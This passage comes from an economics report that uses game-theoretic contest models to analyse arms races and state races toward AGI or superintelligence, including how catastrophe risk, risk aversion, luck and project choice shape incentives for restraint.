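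*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose either a baseline path to AGI or an accelerated one with less attention to its dangers. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both also suffer a shared loss that represents catastrophe.

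A country that accelerates alone gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and bears the shared cost. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, here structured as a trust dilemma. The paper's title therefore covers only one of its two cases. Its ½ − *x* equals *w* − ½. If a lone racer is first 65% of the time, the shared cost must exceed 15% of the gap between being first and second for restraint to be possible.

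The shared cost does not affect the defensive motive, because once the rival has accelerated, both countries bear the cost anyway, and accelerating too still improves a country's odds of being first. Like risk aversion in the contest over the province, the cost gives a country a reason not to be the first to break mutual restraint, but no reason to hold back against a rival who is already racing.

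Risk aversion makes no difference in the RAND game. If both countries take the baseline path, one still reaches AGI first, so each faces the same even odds as when both race, only without the loss that racing imposes on both. Neither outcome guarantees a country half of the prize, so even an extremely risk-averse government would find them equally risky. The baseline path is a slower race, which does not count as restraint under the definition in the first section. If the countries could instead agree to build AGI together, or not to build it, each would have something certain to lose by racing, and a cautious government would be less tempted to race. The RAND result may therefore understate the room for restraint, but only if restraint would really stop the contest.

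### A stag hunt at one in ten

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, compares building nuclear weapons with firing them. Building costs a country 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from the other. Each country is therefore better off by 1 if it builds, whatever the other does, which makes building a prisoner's dilemma. Firing is different if both countries can retaliate. A country that strikes first ends up with −2, compared with 0 if nobody strikes. But if the other country is going to strike, striking too reduces the damage from −5 to −4. This makes firing a stag hunt, in which a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will also hold back is more than one third.

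The author argues that the race for superintelligence resembles the firing of nuclear weapons. If neither country builds it, nothing changes. If one builds alone, it is certain to get there first, and if both build, each has an even chance. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9. At a 10% chance of disaster, building alone is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as not building. If the chance is higher, a country does better not to build if its rival doesn't, and the game is a stag hunt.

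The post responds to Hunter Ash, who wrote that restraint fails unless the chance of disaster is far above 50%. That threshold is right only if disaster is about as bad as victory is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A reader commented that victory might mean control of all the resources of the future, so its value could match or exceed the loss from disaster, but added that real decision-makers do not think like utilitarians. Most of the disagreement between the post and Ash is about the ratio of disaster's harm to victory's benefit, and neither has evidence about the ratio governments use.

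Passing the threshold does not make restraint likely, however. At an 11% chance of disaster, a country loses only 0.10 by building alone. If its rival builds, building too gives it an even chance of victory instead of certain defeat, a gain of 0.89. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the country is at least 90% sure that its rival will hold back too. That figure falls to 44% when the chance of disaster is 20%, twice the threshold. The post concludes that an agreement is feasible in a stag hunt, which is correct in the narrow sense that neither side would want to break it first. The post adds that verification and assurance are the hard part, which is especially true near the threshold.

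The author also points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad defeat is, so Ash's fear of losing the race can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is true, but the fear can still raise the trust needed for restraint. If defeat is three times as bad as victory is good, the trust needed at a 20% chance of disaster rises from 44% to 62%, and racing becomes risk-dominant. In the post, a lone builder always wins (*w* = 1), so fear of defeat gives a country no reason to refrain when its rival refrains and a strong reason to build when its rival builds. In the province, a lone racer can lose, so the same fear also makes racing alone less attractive. If defeat is less bad than victory is good, the post's game becomes a deadlock when the chance of disaster is low. This fits the model, because *h* is then below one half.

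### States that mainly want to survive

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, started from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage (a *q* near 1). The other is defensive realism, the theory that states care above all about their own survival. They argued that these assumptions also make a race very dangerous. A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack the project before it was finished, and a system able to defeat a superpower's army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even a controlled system could end democracy in the country that built it.

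They concluded that the race is a trust dilemma. On the reading of their table that fits their definition of that game, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Racing therefore loses a state 8 if the other cooperates and gains it 1 if the other races, so cooperating is the better choice whenever a state thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above one in nine. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the gap between 10 and 2, which reflects a judgement that even a state that raced unopposed would probably meet one of the disasters.

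With preferences like these, a trust dilemma may not require the disasters. A state that cares only about survival values half of the province almost as much as all of it, so its *h* is close to 1. Its temptation is then about −*q*(1 − *w*) − *c*, which is negative for every technology, including a perfectly safe one that guarantees victory. Defensive realism is therefore enough to produce a trust dilemma whenever racing has any cost. But if governments also want supremacy, *h* is lower, and the case against a prisoner's dilemma depends on the dangers of the race.

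Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, and that verification could be far from perfect, because the trust needed falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. The trust needed does fall if only the payoff of mutual restraint changes, but it can rise if other payoffs change. For the square-root states with *w* at 0.65, raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.9 widens the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing from 0.13 to 0.24, yet the trust needed rises from 12% to 46%. This is because the more decisive technology makes a mutual race worse, but makes being the only one to hold back worse still.

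One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If the United States wants to survive, it builds, because its chance of survival is 90% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The example concerns a state about to finish, while the table describes states at the start, but both are trust dilemmas, and the example requires eight times as much trust.

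### When a second racer adds to the danger

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a moratorium on superintelligence, models states that differ in capability. Each state either pauses, which makes its own programme perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, or more if some benefits spill over. Catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1. The 15% is a rough figure from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes.

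The formulas in the appendix give the outcomes for two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, using the paper's lower setting for uncertainty, at which a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. If *C* is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and the trust needed falls from about 79% at a *C* of 2 to about 31% at a *C* of 4. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

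The zone in which pausing is best even against a racer has no counterpart in the RAND game or the LessWrong post. In those two, once the rival is racing, racing too does not make disaster any more likely. In Roussel and colleagues' game, disaster depends on who wins and how carefully the winner worked. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 12% when one state races and 15% when both do. Fear of disaster can therefore offset the defensive motive to race, as well as the temptation, if a second racer adds to the danger. Whether a second racer does so in real AI projects is an empirical question, and it probably deserves more attention than what the game is called. Abraham and colleagues list the same possibility among the extensions of their model.

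Doubling the uncertainty setting from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two boundaries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, and the lone racer's chance of winning from 82% to 68%. Roussel and colleagues describe the setting as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always succeeds, and the setting changes how much speed affects which one. This is the "luck" of the first section, and it helps restraint by lowering *w*. Uncertainty that made both projects likely to fail would not have the same effect.

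States of unequal capability can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it pauses to avoid catastrophe. The weaker state races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. In the low-uncertainty setting, if the leader would win 90% of the time when both made the same choice, subversion occurs for any *C* between about 1.0 and 3.7. Trust does not solve this problem, because the weaker state wants to race even when it is certain that the leader has paused.

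Roussel and colleagues thought that the room for a moratorium was still limited, but growing, because people have become more worried about losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. It shows that concern has risen among researchers and the public, and that governments have spent some money on it, but it is little help in estimating *C*, which measures how a government weighs catastrophe against victory over a rival. A government with a *C* of 1 and a government with a *C* of 10 could both set up a safety institute, but in a contest between equals the first would race and the second would pause.

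## How much effort do rivals spend when outcomes are more decisive?

In the model so far, every state that raced had the same fixed cost, *c*. Real states can choose how much money and talent to commit and, on a dangerous project, how much safety to give up for speed. If a technology makes decisive outcomes more common, an extra unit of effort is more likely to matter, so both sides usually try harder. When the rivals are equal, their extra effort cancels out, leaving both worse off even if neither minds risk.

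### The contest success function

Economists link effort to winning with a contest success function, a formula that turns what each side spends into its chance of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied how people compete for privileges such as monopolies. If one side spends *x* and the other *y*, the first wins with probability

*x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ).

The exponent *r* measures how responsive the contest is to spending. If *r* is 1, a side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 67% of the time. If *r* is 2, it wins 80% of the time, and if *r* is ½, only 59%. As *r* approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches 50%, whatever the two sides spend.

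Stalemates still happen with probability 1 − *q* and are worth *h* to each side. Each unit of effort reduces a side's utility by one unit, whatever the outcome. The first side's payoff is *q* times its chance of winning, plus (1 − *q*)*h*, minus its effort, *x*.

When both sides spend the same amount *x*, a small extra unit raises a side's chance of winning a decisive contest by *r*/(4*x*). That only matters if the contest is decisive, so the extra unit is worth *qr*/(4*x*). Each side keeps spending until this equals 1, the cost of the unit. Equal rivals therefore each spend

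*x* = *qr*/4.

With *r* = 1, each side spends 0.05 at *q* = 0.2 and 0.225 at *q* = 0.9. Their chances of winning are still equal, so a risk-neutral side's payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.275. In the second section, which left out this spending, a risk-neutral side got ½ from a mutual race at every *q*. Including the spending gives it a reason to dislike the more decisive technology.

Neither the formula nor the defensive motive in the last section contains *h*, so risk-averse rivals spend as much as risk-neutral ones. But risk-averse rivals lose more. With square-root utility, a side's payoff falls from 0.62 to 0.30, and a little under half of that loss comes from the added risk.

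Rivals of either kind therefore gain more from mutual restraint as *q* rises. But Tullock's formula also makes restraint very hard to keep. A side that spends no effort is certain to lose a decisive contest to a rival that spends any at all, so a lone racer can win one with almost no effort. Its gain is close to *q*(1 − *h*), which at *q* = 0.9 is 0.45 for a risk-neutral side and 0.26 for one with square-root utility. This is the case where *w* = 1.

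### More extreme stakes, more luck

People use "variance" to mean both extreme stakes and luck, which have opposite effects on effort. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) gives the clearest account of luck. Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain why a vice-president's pay might triple on the day she becomes president, even though her skills don't. They suggested that the president's salary is a prize, which makes people work harder while they are still competing for it.

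In their model, two workers each choose how much to invest in skill. A worker's output is her skill plus luck, and the worker with the higher output gets the larger of two fixed prizes. In equilibrium, each invests until the marginal cost of skill equals

(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two prizes. The term *g*(0) is the probability density of the difference in luck at zero. It measures how often luck leaves two equally skilled workers so close that a little more skill would decide the result.

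Suppose the winner gets $100,000 more than the loser, and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000 of output. An extra dollar of expected output then raises a worker's expected pay by about 56 cents. If the standard deviation doubles, the same dollar raises it by only 28 cents, because luck more often outweighs small differences in expected output. To restore the incentive, the firm would have to double the gap between the prizes.

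A larger gap between the prizes raises the stakes, and more noise increases the role of luck. In Tullock's formula, a higher *q* raises the stakes and a lower *r* adds luck. The table shows what happens when a technology makes decisive outcomes more common and also makes the winner harder to predict from spending.

| Contest | Chance of winning if you spend twice as much | Effort by each side | Payoff, risk-neutral | Payoff, square-root utility |
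| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q* = 0.2, *r* = 1 | 67% | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.616 |
| *q* = 0.9, *r* = 1 | 67% | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.296 |
| *q* = 0.9, *r* = 0.5 | 59% | 0.113 | 0.388 | 0.408 |
| *q* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2 | 53% | 0.045 | 0.455 | 0.476 |

In the last row, luck has brought effort back to slightly below its original level, and the risk-neutral side is as well off as it was with the old weapons. The risk-averse side is worse off, because it still faces a gamble over the whole province in nine contests out of ten. Luck does not make that gamble riskier for equal rivals, since each wins half of the decisive contests whatever *r* is. So if equal rivals could choose, they would want more luck and less extreme stakes.

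Less luck can raise effort only up to a point. Lazear and Rosen noted that a contest of this kind may have no stable level of effort unless chance is a significant factor. Nalebuff and Stiglitz showed why in *Prizes and incentives* (1983). With almost no luck, a very small prize is enough to make a worker match her opponent's effort, but she would then do better to stop working, because she would give up only an even chance of a tiny prize and save the whole cost of her effort. In Tullock's formula, the limit is *r* = 2. At that value, with *q* = 0.9, each side spends 0.45 and is left with 0.05, which is also what it would get by spending nothing and hoping for a stalemate. Above 2, equal rivals can't settle on a single level of spending, and each does best to vary its spending unpredictably.

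### When effort can break a stalemate

So far, we have assumed that the chance of a stalemate doesn't depend on how much the two sides spend. That is doubtful for most wars, since a large enough army can sometimes break through a line that would stop a smaller one.

The formula in the second section, which treats Nature as a third contestant, allows for this. *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (Blavatskyy, 2010) derives it, among other functions, from basic assumptions about how contests work. If Nature's stock of arms is *N* and each side's strength is what it spends, two risk-neutral rivals who each keep half the prize after a draw will each spend ¼ − *N*/2. The chance of a decisive outcome, *q*, will be 1 − 2*N*, so each side's effort is again *q*/4. As *N* falls from 0.4 to 0.05, *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and each side's effort rises from 0.05 to 0.225. If *N* is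 ½ or more, neither side spends anything.

Risk aversion reduces effort here, even though effort is still a separate cost, because each extra unit makes a stalemate less likely and a risk-averse side values the stalemate. Rivals with square-root utility spend nothing if *N* is above about 0.29. If a new weapon left *N* at 0.4, they would still spend nothing, but if it left *N* at 0.05, they would each spend about 0.21, nearly as much as risk-neutral rivals. A modest improvement in weapons might therefore start an arms race between risk-neutral states but not between risk-averse ones, while a large improvement would start one in either case.

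Stalemates can also come from a required winning margin. Nalebuff and Stiglitz considered an employer who pays two risk-averse workers by rank but declares a tie unless one beats the other by a set gap. After a tie, each gets the average of the two prizes. If luck is symmetric and the employer can also adjust the prizes, some positive gap always improves the contest. A very small gap barely reduces the incentive to work, because the workers are almost as likely to finish a small distance apart as exactly level. But it spares them the gamble over the prizes whenever they finish close together.

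This makes effort less sensitive to the chance of stalemate than *qr*/4 suggests, because a worker who is likely to tie still has a reason to try: extra effort might carry her past the gap. Suppose luck follows a bell curve and the gap is wide enough that 80% of contests between equals end in a tie. The return to extra effort is then 44% of what it would be with no gap, whereas the simple formula gives 20%. Narrowing the gap until only 10% end in a tie multiplies the return by about 2.3, instead of 4.5.

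Imhof and Kräkel (2014), in *Tournaments with gaps*, studied an employer who can't prove to a court how well each worker performed. Bonuses for individual performance don't work, because the employer could always claim that everyone did badly. A fixed total of prize money does work, because the employer must pay it to someone. They found that, for given prizes, requiring a minimum gap in performance to win the top prize lowers effort. The employer still gains from the gap because it partly insures workers, who then accept a smaller prize for losing. The smaller prize saves money and restores the incentive to work. If the law forbids prizes below zero, workers earn more than it takes to get them to participate, so the employer gains nothing from insuring them and the best gap is zero.

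Two states fighting over a province have no employer who can adjust the prizes when the technology changes, so only the part of this result about fixed prizes applies to them. If a new weapon narrows the margin needed for victory, both states try harder and lose insurance.

More decisive outcomes do not always increase effort, however. In *Contests with draws*, Vesperoni and Yildizparlak found a class of contests in which equilibrium effort can be higher than in a Tullock contest without draws, even if a draw is worth nothing. They argue that the possibility of a draw can make the competition fiercer. For example, if a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending raised to the power 1.5, equal rivals draw about 29% of the time. Each spends 0.265 of the prize's value, whether a draw pays nothing or half the prize, compared with 0.25 if its chance of winning were simply its share.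 A technology that removed these draws would slightly reduce spending.

A required winning margin can also raise effort when chance would otherwise make a contest lopsided. *Ex post unbalanced tournaments* studies contests in which circumstances will favour one side, which is then likely to win whatever the other does, but nobody knows beforehand which side that will be. It shows that a required margin can be effective in these contests because it leaves the result open. Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) studied a minimum standard that the winner must pass as well as beating the rivals. They found that the best standard is always at a peak in the distribution of performance, where a little more effort is most likely to make the difference.

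Rivals' effort depends on how much one more unit of effort changes their chances of victory and defeat, not on the frequency of stalemates itself. Making stalemates rarer usually increases this effect, but sometimes doesn't.

### Guns, butter and anarchy

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who studied conflict, pointed out that people can make a living by producing things or by taking what others produce, and asked what happens when rivals must also produce what they are fighting over. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, gives a simple version in which two countries divide their resources between guns and butter. Each country's chance of winning depends on both countries' guns, through Tullock's formula with decisiveness *r*, and the winner gets all the butter. Equally productive countries put a share *r*/(1 + *r*) of their resources into guns, which is a third if *r* is ½, half if *r* is 1 and two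 thirds if *r* is 2. Since guns come at the expense of butter, a higher *r* always makes both countries poorer. Skaperdas suggests that *r* was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

In Skaperdas's model, wars never end in a draw. Suppose instead that a war is decisive with probability *q* and that each country keeps its own butter in a stalemate. If *r* = 1 and both countries are risk-neutral, each puts a share *q*/2 of its resources into guns, so increasing *q* from 0.2 to 0.9 raises military spending from 10% to 45% of resources.

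Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied when anarchy can last. By anarchy he meant a system in which rivals seize and defend resources without any authority above them, which he thought could be orderly but was fragile. He found that it lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum that the rivals need to survive. Otherwise it dissolves, either into something formless or into a more organised system such as a hierarchy. His "decisiveness parameter" is the *r* in Tullock's formula, which measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning, whereas *q* measures how often anyone wins at all.

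*r* might matter so much because it affects how much a weaker side gains from a little effort. A side that puts in a tenth as much effort as its rival wins 24% of the time when *r* is ½, 9% when *r* is 1 and only 1% when *r* is 2. When *r* is below 1, the first units of effort are very productive, so even a poor side finds it worthwhile to make some effort. When *r* is above 1, those first units barely raise its chance of winning, and a side that has fallen far behind may as well give up.

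Hirshleifer treated each group as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, put the breakdown in that model at a decisiveness parameter above one. When Hausken instead let each group consist of individuals who would rather leave the fighting to others, fighting and production could continue together even at high values of the parameter, although the equilibrium became gradually easier to upset. A government that can tax and conscript probably behaves more like Hirshleifer's single actor than a loose tribe does.

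### Does risk aversion reduce effort?

When effort doesn't draw on the wealth at stake, risk aversion reduces it only if effort makes stalemates rarer. But a state usually pays for weapons from the same treasury that victory would fill. Spending leaves it poorer whether it wins or loses, and a risk-averse state is hurt more by this if it loses, because it is already poor.

A cautious state therefore has a reason to spend more effort, because effort makes defeat less likely, and a reason to spend less, because effort makes defeat worse. Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, found that risk aversion has no definite effect on spending that improves a contestant's chance of winning. (Rent-seeking is spending to win a prize instead of producing something.) But risk aversion always reduces spending that makes the prize larger, because someone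 who pays to enlarge a prize she may not win widens the gap between winning and losing.

Treich (2010), in *Risk-aversion and prudence in rent-seeking games*, proved that when two equal rivals compete in a single period, risk aversion lowers their effort compared with risk neutrality if and only if they are prudent. With more than two equal rivals, prudence is enough for risk aversion to lower effort. A person is prudent if the value of an extra dollar falls at a slowing rate as she gets richer (her marginal utility is convex in wealth). Anyone who becomes less averse to a given gamble as she grows richer is prudent, including people with square-root or logarithmic utility.

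When two equal states compete in a contest that always ends decisively, a prudent state spends less than a risk-neutral one. Extra effort makes a state more likely to end up rich as the winner instead of poor as the loser. The value of that gain depends on the average value of an extra dollar over the whole range between those two positions. The cost of the effort depends only on the value of an extra dollar at the two ends, because the state will finish at one or the other. A prudent state's marginal utility curves upwards, so the average at the ends is higher than the average over the range. At the level of effort a risk-neutral state would choose, the cost of extra effort therefore exceeds the gain.

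With *r* = 1, a risk-neutral state spends 0.25 of the province's value. A state with square-root utility spends 0.24 if its other wealth equals the value of the province, 0.22 if it has half that and 0.17 if it has a quarter. A state with quadratic utility, whose marginal utility falls in a straight line, spends exactly 0.25 however much it dislikes risk. If its marginal utility curved downwards instead, it would spend more than a risk-neutral state.

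When stalemates are possible, a prudent state does not always spend less than a risk-neutral one. A state with square-root utility and other wealth worth half the province spends 0.20 at *q* = 0.9, compared with 0.225 for a risk-neutral state. At *q* = 0.2, it spends slightly more than the risk-neutral state, 0.051 against 0.050, because most contests end in stalemate, an intermediate outcome in which it misses the money less. Its spending still rises about fourfold from *q* = 0.2 to *q* = 0.9, so risk aversion of this kind does little to slow an arms race that has already begun.

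The result also depends on when the state pays. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, let contestants spend in one period and receive the prize in the next. Greater risk aversion then lowers effort even without assuming prudence. If a state is no richer when it spends than it would be after losing, every dollar it gives up is worth more than the average dollar it might win. Research programmes often take years before they can win, so this model may suit a technology race better than one in which states spend and receive the prize at the same time.

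Limits on losses can have the opposite effect. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, which caps what a loser can lose. Without that cap, there is no general rule about who has the better chance. If the contestants share the prize according to their efforts, attitudes to risk make no difference.

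Suppose that a regime falls if it loses, so it has to repay the debts from its effort only if it wins. A cautious regime will give up a large part of the prize to avoid ending with nothing. If a regime with square-root utility faces a risk-neutral one, with *r* = 1 and every contest decisive, the cautious regime spends 0.47, its rival spends 0.36, and the cautious regime wins 56% of the time. Two cautious regimes each spend 0.50, while two risk-neutral ones each spend 0.33, so in this case fear of defeat makes the race more intense. Wars that threaten a regime's survival may be like this, though a government that cares what happens to its people after a defeat would still consider the burden its effort leaves them.

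Even without such a cap, it can be hard to predict how much rivals with different attitudes to risk will spend. Ireland (2004) modelled a contest whose players differ only in their aversion to risk. Total spending was lower when the players were more risk-averse, but in some equilibria the more risk-averse player spent more than the other.

Attitudes to risk have not proved a better guide to effort in experiments. Schmidt, Shupp and Walker compared people's choices in three contests that are equivalent for risk-neutral players but usually not for others. No mix of risk preferences could explain those choices if everyone responded perfectly to everyone else. The researchers came much closer by assuming that people differ in their attitudes to risk and also make mistakes, but are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff.

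## Who gambles on the riskier technology, the leader or the laggard?

Rivals choose which project to work on as well as how hard to work on it. One weapons programme may promise steady progress, while another may bring a breakthrough or nothing. So far, this report has treated luck as something neither side controls. When each side can choose how much its project depends on luck, the side that is behind usually prefers a riskier project and the leader a safer one.

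### Why the side behind gambles

Suppose two states are racing for a weapon that will win the whole province, and one of them is a point behind. It can choose a safe project that adds half a point for certain, or a risky one that is equally likely to add two points or cost two points. The safe project has the higher average gain, 0.5 points compared with 0. But if the leader stands still, the laggard always ends up half a point short with the safe project, while with the risky one it ends up a point ahead half the time.

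Even a risk-averse laggard prefers the risky project. It will end up with everything or nothing, so its expected utility is its chance of winning, whatever its *h*, and a 50% chance of the province is better than none. It should even accept a project that adds two points one time in ten and otherwise subtracts ten, an average change of −8.8 points. This assumes that a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. A state that would have to live with the results of a failed programme, such as an empty treasury, has a reason to be more careful.

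The leader can choose a project too. The table shows the laggard's chance of winning in each case.

| What the leader does | Laggard plays safe | Laggard gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays safe | 0% | 50% |
| Gambles on a different risky project | 50% | 25% |
| Copies the laggard's project | 0% | 0% |

Copying the laggard's gamble preserves the leader's one-point lead because both states then succeed or fail together. A sailor who is ahead late in a race often turns whenever the boat behind turns, for the same reason. The laggard therefore wants a project whose success is unrelated to that of the leader's project, and preferably one the leader doesn't know about.

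A leader that can't copy usually does best to play safe. The table looks like an exception because its risky project has only two possible results, and a success puts the leader out of reach, so a leader facing a gambling laggard does better to gamble too. If the results instead follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points, a gambling laggard wins 23% of the time against a leader who plays safe and 36% against one who gambles separately. Two separate gambles spread out the final gap more than one does, which helps the laggard because it needs a large change in the gap to win.

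A variance-increasing technology strengthens the laggard's motive to gamble. If stalemates happen with a fixed probability, gambling against a leader who plays safe raises the laggard's payoff by *q*/2. The gain is 0.1 at *q* = 0.2 and 0.45 at *q* = 0.9.

The change is sharper if stalemates happen when the two sides finish close together. Suppose a side with the old weapons needed a lead of more than one point to win, and the leader would finish exactly one point ahead if both played safe. The laggard would then be sure to keep its half of the province by playing safe. If it gambled, success would bring only another stalemate and failure would lose the province, so even a risk-seeking laggard would play safe. If a new weapon lets any lead win, playing safe means certain defeat, so even the most cautious laggard gambles.

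The laggard's gamble also makes a lead less valuable. If a state that held back can still gamble on another project, a lone racer's chance of winning, *w*, is lower than it would otherwise be. That weakens both the temptation and the defensive motive to race.

### Do research races reward too much risk?

Two equal states have no such reason to gamble over the province, because if their projects have symmetrical results, each wins half the time whichever project it picks. Firms in a research race are different, because a better invention usually earns a larger prize. Economists have asked whether these firms take more risk than society would want.

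Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two equal, risk-neutral firms that each choose one research project. The firm with the better result receives the whole value of its invention to society, and the other receives nothing. Society benefits only from the better result, since a second way of making the same thing adds nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that when projects have the same average result but differ in how widely their results spread, competition encourages firms to choose projects that are too risky.

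This can happen because a winning firm collects the full value of its invention, including the part that the rival's invention would have provided anyway. Suppose the rival's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a firm can have either a sure result of ½ or a coin toss between 0 and 1. With the sure result, the firm wins half the time and earns ¼ on average. With the toss, it earns ½ on average, which is ¼ more. Society gets the better of the two firms' results, and the average of that rises by only an eighth, from 0.625 to 0.75. If the toss costs 0.2 more than the sure project, the firm will choose it even though society loses on average.

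The bias can go the other way if the rival's results have a different spread. Suppose most of them are small and a few are very large (an exponential distribution with an average of 1), and the firm chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 1 or 3. The firm gains only about 0.01 from the gamble, while society gains about 0.07. A sure 2 already beats the rival 86% of the time, and a result of 1 would make the firm more likely to lose. Society loses less from a result of 1 because it can use the rival's result when that is better.

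Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied a single round of winner-take-all patent competition. They found that the difference between the risk firms choose and the risk society would choose depends on how skewed the distribution of discovery dates is and how risk-averse the parties are, and that it doesn't always run in the same direction.

Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, reached the opposite conclusion from Dasgupta and Maskin. In his simple contest model of product innovation, competing firms take too little risk from society's point of view. Much may depend on how much of an invention's value the winner keeps. Dasgupta and Maskin gave the winner all of it to isolate the effect of competition. If real firms keep a smaller share of the value of a great breakthrough than of a modest improvement,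 they will undervalue projects that could lead to breakthroughs.

Competition also affects whether rivals work on the same thing. Suppose two firms each have some chance of success and split the prize if both succeed. If they choose less similar projects, it becomes less likely that both succeed and equally less likely that both fail. Society gains when one firm succeeds where both would have failed, but each firm gets only half of that gain. Each therefore spends too little on being different, which fits Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Letina (2016) found in *The road not taken* that more intense competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop, and that a merger reduces both variety and duplication. This suggests that states in an arms race may explore more kinds of weapon than a single power would, although a leader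 that wants to copy its rival reduces that variety.

Risky projects can be attractive even without rivals. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, found that if two projects have the same expected difficulty, a riskier one is always better than a safe one. Suppose a prize is worth 6 and each step of research costs 1. A project that needs exactly five steps earns 1. Another project is equally likely to need one step or nine, which is also five on average. A firm can try one step and stop if that isn't enough, which earns 5 half the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 2. The riskier project earns more because the firm can limit its loss by stopping. A government that isn't behind may therefore still pick a speculative weapons programme, planning to cancel it if it goes badly.

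### How the choice changes during a race

A state that is behind today may be ahead in five years, so it has to consider how a gamble affects its later position. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, studied a race with no fixed end, in which each player repeatedly chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. He found sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the safe way and the laggard the risky one, but he didn't claim that this pattern holds in every race.

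In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) modeled two players who compete in continuous time and whose choices change only the variance of the gap between them, not its average movement. They proved that there is an equilibrium in which patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. They also gave a simple condition under which both players choose risk.

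The payoffs explain the pattern. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Cabral and Anderson assumed that what a player earns at each moment rises with its lead but stays within fixed limits. A player far behind is close to the lower limit and has little to lose, while a player far ahead has little to gain. Suppose level players earn 0.50 each, a player two points behind earns 0.02 and a player two points ahead earns 0.98, while a player four points behind earns almost 0 and a player four points ahead almost 1. A gamble with even odds of moving two points up or down then raises the trailing player's average earnings from 0.02 to 0.25 and lowers the leader's from 0.98 to 0.75.

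A risk-neutral laggard behaves as if it liked risk, and a risk-neutral leader as if it disliked it, so an observer can't infer their attitudes to risk from these choices. Patience probably matters because an impatient player considers only small changes around its present position, where earnings might be convex or concave.

### When the gamble can hurt everyone

In these models, a gamble that fails leaves the laggard no worse off than if it had not gambled. But with some technologies, a hurried attempt can also cause a disaster for both sides, which may give a state that is far behind a reason to give up instead of gambling.

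Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper marked as preliminary, modelled two states that gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build, which is more likely to bring victory but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it safely. Victory is worth 0, disaster −1 and defeat −*e*. Stafford and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the states and assume it is below 1, so each state would rather lose than share a disaster.

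Whether a laggard cuts corners can be worked out in a simplified case, in which waiting means certain defeat. Suppose each attempt has a probability *P* of ending the race, through victory or disaster, and a probability *d* of causing a disaster. The laggard gains *e* if it wins and loses an additional 1 − *e* if it causes a disaster, so the attempt is worth making if

*eP* > *d*.

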